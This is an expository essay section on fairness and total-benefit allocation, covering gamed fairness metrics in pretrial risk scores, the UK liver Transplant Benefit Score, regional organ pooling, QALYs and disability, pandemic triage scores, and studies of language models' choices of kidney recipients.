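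Fairness criteria that are easy to check can also be easy to satisfy dishonestly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court official who wants to release every white defendant. In both groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official gives Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores the same information about white defendants and scores them all at 20%. Each score is accurate on average, and the official detains everyone above 30% regardless of race, so no white defendant is detained. Comparing detention rates would reveal the problem, which is a good reason to publish several statistics even if no algorithm can equalise them all.

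Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider the criteria useful as warnings that an algorithm may be harming one group more than another, but they object to using them as targets. In 2019, Idaho legislators proposed requiring equal error rates in the tools courts use before trial, though the bill did not pass. A tool could satisfy such a law by making more errors about everyone. A duty to report each group's error rates, not just the gap between them, would reveal this.

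Another defence of parity is that equal treatment expresses equal status. On this view, the reason for an equal rate matters as well as the rate itself. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the Supreme Court upheld the closures. Benton County, Oregon, once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute. Both governments reached parity by giving a benefit to nobody, but Jackson wanted to avoid sharing the pools with Black residents, while Benton County acted in support of same-sex couples, as a temporary step towards including them.

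Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down can sometimes be justified, for example to remove an entrenched advantage or to press for change. A developer might deliberately make a product worse for its best-served customers, so that the company cannot sell it until it works for everyone. This could help a minority in the long run, but only if the company responds by improving the product. In practice, software that levels down does so because that is the most accurate way to close a gap, and nobody has to justify it by showing that it removes an advantage or presses for change.

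Some writers defend parity as a correction for past injustice. *Reprogramming Fairness*, a law review article, proposes equalised odds for the algorithms that judges use in sentencing, on the model of affirmative action in higher education. The case is strong where discrimination has distorted the data. If a model overstates Black defendants' risk by half, raising their threshold from 20% to 30% restores the same standard for everyone. But the size of this correction depends on the measurement error, and it would equalise error rates only by coincidence.

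Past injustice may also have made the groups' true risks different by limiting people's education and work, which better measurement cannot correct. A utilitarian could still favour a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group if detention does that group more lasting damage. Huq (2019) proposes judging criminal justice algorithms by their long-term effects on racial stratification instead of by abstract definitions of fairness. By that standard, detaining fewer Black defendants could be an improvement if it kept more parents at home and in work, or a mistake if it led to more violence in their neighbourhoods. The Broward County estimates cannot show whether it would be an improvement, because they include only the immediate effects of crime and detention.

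## Organ allocation and health rationing by total benefit

Health services sometimes set out to maximise total welfare, which banks and courts rarely do. They have too few organs, beds or dollars for everyone who needs them, so they need a rule for deciding who gets them. Researchers can use their records to find out which groups lose under that rule, and whether the loss comes from adding up benefits or from how officials measure them.

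### The Transplant Benefit Score

On 31 March 2025, 781 people were on the UK waiting list for a liver, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that runs organ donation. Until 20 March 2018, the agency offered most livers to a transplant centre, usually one near the donor, and the centre chose the patient. Since then, its National Liver Offering Scheme has offered many livers from brain-dead donors to a named patient anywhere in the country. The most urgent cases still come first. For most other adults, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score determines the order.

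NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, defines the score as the difference between two predictions:

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years without a transplant

The score is in days, and nobody can gain more than five years, or about 1,826 days. The subtraction takes account of both how soon a patient would die without a transplant and how long they would survive after one. Ranking patients by urgency alone would give livers to some people whom a transplant could hardly help, and ranking them by survival after the operation alone would favour people who could safely wait.

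*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the designers chose this formula. They simulated all three rules on past patients and compared total deaths on the waiting list and total years of life, and the benefit score did best. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival after joining the list rose, while survival after transplantation did not get worse.

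This comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes, such as better care, and later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, though the pandemic disrupted part of this period.

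### Older and younger patients

The scheme moved livers from younger to older patients. To find out why, researchers calculated scores for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease. The Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed these patients between 2002 and 2023, and the researchers filled gaps in the records with synthetic data. Older and younger patients were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease, but their scores differed greatly. The table gives medians in days, so the third row is not exactly the difference between the first two.

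| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Predicted survival without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the second row. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill first. The US and Eurotransplant programmes, which the researchers used for comparison, did not prioritise patients by age.

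Waiting times show the same pattern. TechInformed, citing a BBC report on NHS figures, says that patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average before the scheme, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. It puts the later gap at 156 days in one place and more than 200 in another, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Part of the gap predates the algorithm, as agediscrimination.info also points out. The surgeon Nigel Heaton told the BBC that his younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely.

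Defenders of the scheme can reply that it made death rates on the waiting list equal across ages. This is an improvement for older patients, and a longer wait matters less to someone who can survive it. But equal death rates, like the group fairness criteria, do not measure how much each person loses. If a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old both die waiting, the younger person usually loses many more years. Someone who wants to maximise total years of life therefore has no reason to aim for equal death rates.

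### The five-year limit

Predicted survival after a transplant is almost the same for younger and older patients because both figures are close to the five-year maximum, and any years after that do not count. Suppose a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 12 years with one, while a 35-year-old would live 2.4 years without and 30 with. The figures for survival without a transplant are close to the Edinburgh medians, and the others are hypothetical.

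| Years counted | Gain to the 65-year-old | Gain to the 35-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 11.3 | 17.6 |
| Whole life | 11.3 | 27.6 |

If the score counts benefits over only five years, the older patient ranks first, even though the younger one gains more than twice as much over a whole life. The 35-year-old would still rank second with a ten-year limit, and would overtake the older patient only with a limit longer than 13.7 years. In a real population the gap would begin to close sooner, because some older recipients die each year. The younger patient loses in this example because the score leaves out most of the benefit, an omission a utilitarian would want to correct.

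Errors in the predictions could also contribute to younger patients' low scores. According to the methods paper, there are few data on survival without a transplant beyond two years, because by then most patients have had a transplant, died or left the list. Surgeons used to give livers to the sickest patients first, so counting those patients as survivors up to the day of their operation would make waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians tried to adjust for this, but if the adjustment was too small for younger patients, their predicted 861 days would be too long and their scores too low.

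Three kinds of evidence would help separate these explanations from the effect of summing itself:

- A simulation could use the same patients and livers but count survival over whole lifetimes. If younger patients then received many more livers, the five-year limit would be responsible.
- Researchers could compare predicted and actual survival within each age group. A larger error for younger patients would point to the statistical model.
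- Long-term records could show what a delay costs. If a 35-year-old can wait a year for another liver and still live for 30 years afterwards, giving this one to the 65-year-old saves both.

If younger patients were still at a disadvantage when the predictions were accurate and covered whole lives, that disadvantage would come from maximising total benefit. Even they might accept some of it, because giving each liver to the person who cannot wait can save more people of every age. It would be harder to accept if new patients with higher scores kept arriving and the younger ones never reached the top of the list.

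### Giving up life-years for fairer access

In 2021, officials had to decide how to update the score, and total benefit was not their only aim. Patients with liver cancer made up 21% of the waiting list in the simulations but were the first choice for only 5% of livers under the existing formula. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a results paper with the same title as the methods paper, compares fourteen versions of the score, using 1,194 patients and 559 donors from 2018 and 2019. Four of these versions are enough to show the choice officials faced.

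| Version | Deaths or removals from the list through illness | Livers for which a cancer patient came first | Total patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing formula | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Highest patient-years | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| Fewest deaths | 42 | 23% | 3,725 |
| Recommended version | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

The working group rejected versions that gave cancer patients too little priority, including the one with the most patient-years, and others that gave them too much. Compared with the existing formula, its recommended version yields 200 fewer patient-years (about 5% of the total) and prevents only one more death. The working group deliberately accepted a smaller total benefit to give cancer patients better access. The table also shows that "total benefit" is ambiguous, since the version with the fewest deaths yields considerably fewer patient-years than the version with the most.

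In the recommended simulation, adults under 50 received 131 livers, compared with 156 in the actual allocation that year, while people aged 60 or over received 252 instead of 213. The working group attributed this to cancer patients being older on average. The patient-years in the table average fewer than four per person, so this measure, like the score, leaves out much of what a young recipient would gain.

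NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. In March 2025, the British Liver Trust invited patients, in *Your voice matters* (2025), to contribute to a review of whether the scheme should continue in its current form. PSC Support, in *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), called for a review of the weight given to age, independent checking of the algorithm and some allowance for quality of life. NHS Blood and Transplant's (2025) allocation policy, which took effect in October 2025, lists two changes, neither to the score. Late that year, the organisation was still working on changes arising from the review. Mehew, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the score as still in use in July 2026.

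### Pooling organs across regions

Sharing organs over a wider area can also raise total benefit while leaving one group worse off. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions in which patients and organs arrive at random. Some patients die or leave before receiving an organ, and an organ goes to waste if no compatible patient is waiting. Pooling the regions' lists reduces this waste, because an organ that nobody nearby can use may suit someone elsewhere. About a fifth of the kidneys that US surgeons recover go unused.

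A utilitarian policy gives each organ to the compatible patient who would benefit most, wherever that patient lives. In one of Okada's examples, a transplant is worth 2 units to some patients and 1 to others. Each period, region 1 has one organ for two new patients, one of each type, and region 2 has 0.2 organs for six new patients, five of whom would gain 2 units. The table shows the average benefit per patient, which is the chance of a transplant multiplied by its value. The figures come from Okada's formulas for the allocation with the highest total benefit, with ties going to region 1.

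| Patients arriving per period | Separate lists | Highest total | Highest total if no region may lose | Highest total if no type of patient may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1, high benefit (1) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Region 1, low benefit (1) | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Region 2, high benefit (5) | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Region 2, low benefit (1) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
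| Total | 1.46 | 2.36 | 2.21 | 2.12 |

Allocating organs to maximise total benefit raises that total by more than 60% compared with separate lists. But the chance of a transplant falls from 26% to about 2% for low-benefit patients in region 1, who make up an eighth of all patients. Region 1's average benefit also falls, from 0.53 to 0.46, so the region would have a reason to leave the pool.

Okada's alternative maximises the total on condition that no region does worse than it would alone. This lowers the total by about 6% from its maximum and still leaves region 1's low-benefit patients worse off, because gains to the region's other patients make up for their loss. Protecting each type of patient separately lowers it by another 4%. A health service could implement the regional version with a single priority list and a lottery when patients register. In the example, 46% of region 1's low-benefit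 patients would move above region 2's high-benefit patients on the list.

The constraint does not always lower the total. Okada applied a simpler version of the model to the eleven US transplant regions, using kidney data from 2023 and counting every transplant equally. Pooling raised the number of transplants by 2.58%. A single list that gave every patient the same chance left four regions worse off than they would have been without pooling. The constrained policy produced just as many transplants and left no region worse off. When every transplant has the same value, all policies that waste no usable kidney have the same total, so officials can choose among them on other grounds.

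Okada presents the model as a benchmark for one source of waste. The model has only one type of organ and assumes that every patient is equally likely to be compatible. The constraint is better at keeping regions in the pool than at treating patients fairly. It protects whatever each region started with, so under the regional version a high-benefit patient has a 45% chance of a transplant in region 1 and 11% in region 2.

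### Quality-adjusted life years and disability

The liver score gives every extra day of life the same value. Many health services adjust for quality of life as well, by counting quality-adjusted life years (QALYs):

QALYs = years of life × quality weight

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health, which is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as death. Health economists usually derive the weight from surveys, for example by asking how many years of life people would give up to avoid a condition. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses QALYs to advise which treatments the health service should pay for.

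Suppose two people will die soon without a treatment that would give each of them ten more years. One would live those years in full health. The other has a permanent disability, so each year counts as 0.7 QALYs. Treating the first produces 10 QALYs and treating the second produces 7. If the treatment costs $84,000, the cost per QALY is $8,400 for the first and $12,000 for the second, so a service that pays up to $10,000 per QALY would save only the first. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because people already unlucky enough to have a disability also get lower priority for treatment. As in Sen's example, the disabled person loses because the same resources produce less measured benefit.

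The weight may be wrong, because people who live with a disability often rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect. A utilitarian should correct any weight that reflects prejudice. If the true weight were 0.95, the second person's treatment would produce 9.5 QALYs and pass the cost test. But some conditions, such as severe and constant pain, make life much worse, and better surveys would confirm the lower weight. Anyone who still thinks both lives deserve equal priority in those cases has to object to maximising the sum.

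Setting every weight to 1 would remove the disadvantage, but also most of the value of treating disability. A cure that raises a patient's weight from 0.7 to 1 for ten years is worth 3 QALYs, but it would be worth nothing if the weight were already 1. Another measure, equal value of life years gained, counts added years equally for everyone and still counts improvements in quality during years that patients would have lived anyway. It values both life-saving treatments in the example at 10. However, if one drug saves a patient's life and restores full health, and another saves the same patient but leaves a disability, this measure counts the added years the same.

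In the early 1990s, Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. It ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments and planned to pay for the first 587. The ranking drew on a telephone survey in which residents rated life with various symptoms and limitations. In August 1992, the federal health secretary, Louis Sullivan, rejected the plan as incompatible with the Americans with Disabilities Act, partly because the ratings could reflect stereotypes about disabled people's lives. The federal government approved a revised plan in 1993, after Oregon had stopped using the survey's ratings of quality of life. The original aim had a serious utilitarian case, since many of the people who stood to gain had no insurance, and it did not depend on the survey.

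US law now restricts QALYs more directly. Since 2010, the Affordable Care Act has barred Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. A 2024 federal rule bars organisations that receive federal health funding from denying or limiting care by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. They may still use QALYs in other ways, such as comparing how much two treatments improve quality of life. Texas and sixteen other states sued over the rule in September 2024. By early 2026, the states still pursuing the case were focusing on the rule's requirements for care outside institutions, not on its treatment of life extension.

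### Predicted survival in pandemic triage

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many US states planned how to ration ventilators if hospitals ran out. A common method was to rank patients by their chance of leaving hospital alive. If ten ventilators go to people with a 60% chance instead of a 40% chance, two more recipients survive on average. Many plans estimated this chance using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which gives up to four points for problems in each of six organ systems.

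In 2021, Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues tested the score on the records of 113,158 Black and white patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. It overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. Under a widely used triage plan, this error would have kept 9.4% of the Black patients out of the highest priority group. Removing creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, from the score reduced the racial difference in accuracy. Creatinine can be high because of long-standing kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, as well as sudden organ failure.

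A utilitarian has good reason to correct this mistake, because a hospital that underestimates some patients' chances saves fewer lives. Some plans raised a harder problem by giving lower priority to people with illnesses likely to shorten their lives in later years. Several of these illnesses are more common among Black Americans, partly because of poverty and worse access to care. Under these plans, Black patients would be given low priority more often even if every forecast were accurate.

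Counting only five years of life disadvantages young liver patients, while counting whole lifetimes would disadvantage groups with a shorter life expectancy. A hospital that wants to maximise years of life has a reason to count them all, including the years that some patients can expect only because their lives have been easier. To avoid adding to the earlier disadvantage, it could count lives saved instead of years, or give extra weight to people already worse off, but either choice might lower the total number of years.

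### How language models choose kidney recipients

Language models can also apply unstated priorities when asked who should receive an organ. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' answers with people's answers to the same questions in earlier studies. Each question described two patients and one available kidney.

The first set had 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Each model answered the whole set 60 times. Like most people, the models preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers when the patients differed in only one of these respects, but several gave dependants less weight than people did. The models' answers were also much more uniform. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models, depending on the model.

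The second set showed how the models combined considerations. The researchers created eight patients by varying age, drinking and general health, and compared every pair. The 289 human participants usually put age first, but sometimes preferred an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

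These fixed priorities are not utilitarian, even when they concern a factor that affects a transplant's benefit. A rule that maximised total benefit would let a large enough difference in health outweigh a small difference in age. But in a further set of contested cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the expected years gained and the hours a patient would work after the transplant, and less weight to time spent waiting and to obesity.

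When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it much more often than the models did. Training on 3,960 human decisions raised one model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 58% to 77% when there was no coin. Similar training with the coin taught models to use it, but more than 60% of the trained models' flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models did not flip in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had. Dickerson and colleagues worry that a model with one firm answer hides reasonable disagreement. That concern is fair for a model that advises people, but less so for an allocation rule, which ought to treat identical cases alike. For a rule, it matters more whether the priorities are defensible. The scenarios were much simpler than real allocation decisions, and developers have since released far more capable models.

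Newer models behave differently when the question is about blame. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) describes a choice between giving a kidney to a patient who had never engaged in harmful behaviour, giving it to one who had, and deciding by random draw. About 68% of people chose the first patient. Models that reason step by step before answering did so 9.4% of the time, and other models 24.7%. The models' responses acknowledged differences in responsibility but described it as unfair to allocate a kidney on that basis. Their choices are closer than most people's to total utilitarianism, which gives past behaviour no weight unless it affects how much someone would benefit. If both patients would gain equally, the total is the same whoever receives the kidney, so a random draw is as good as any other choice.
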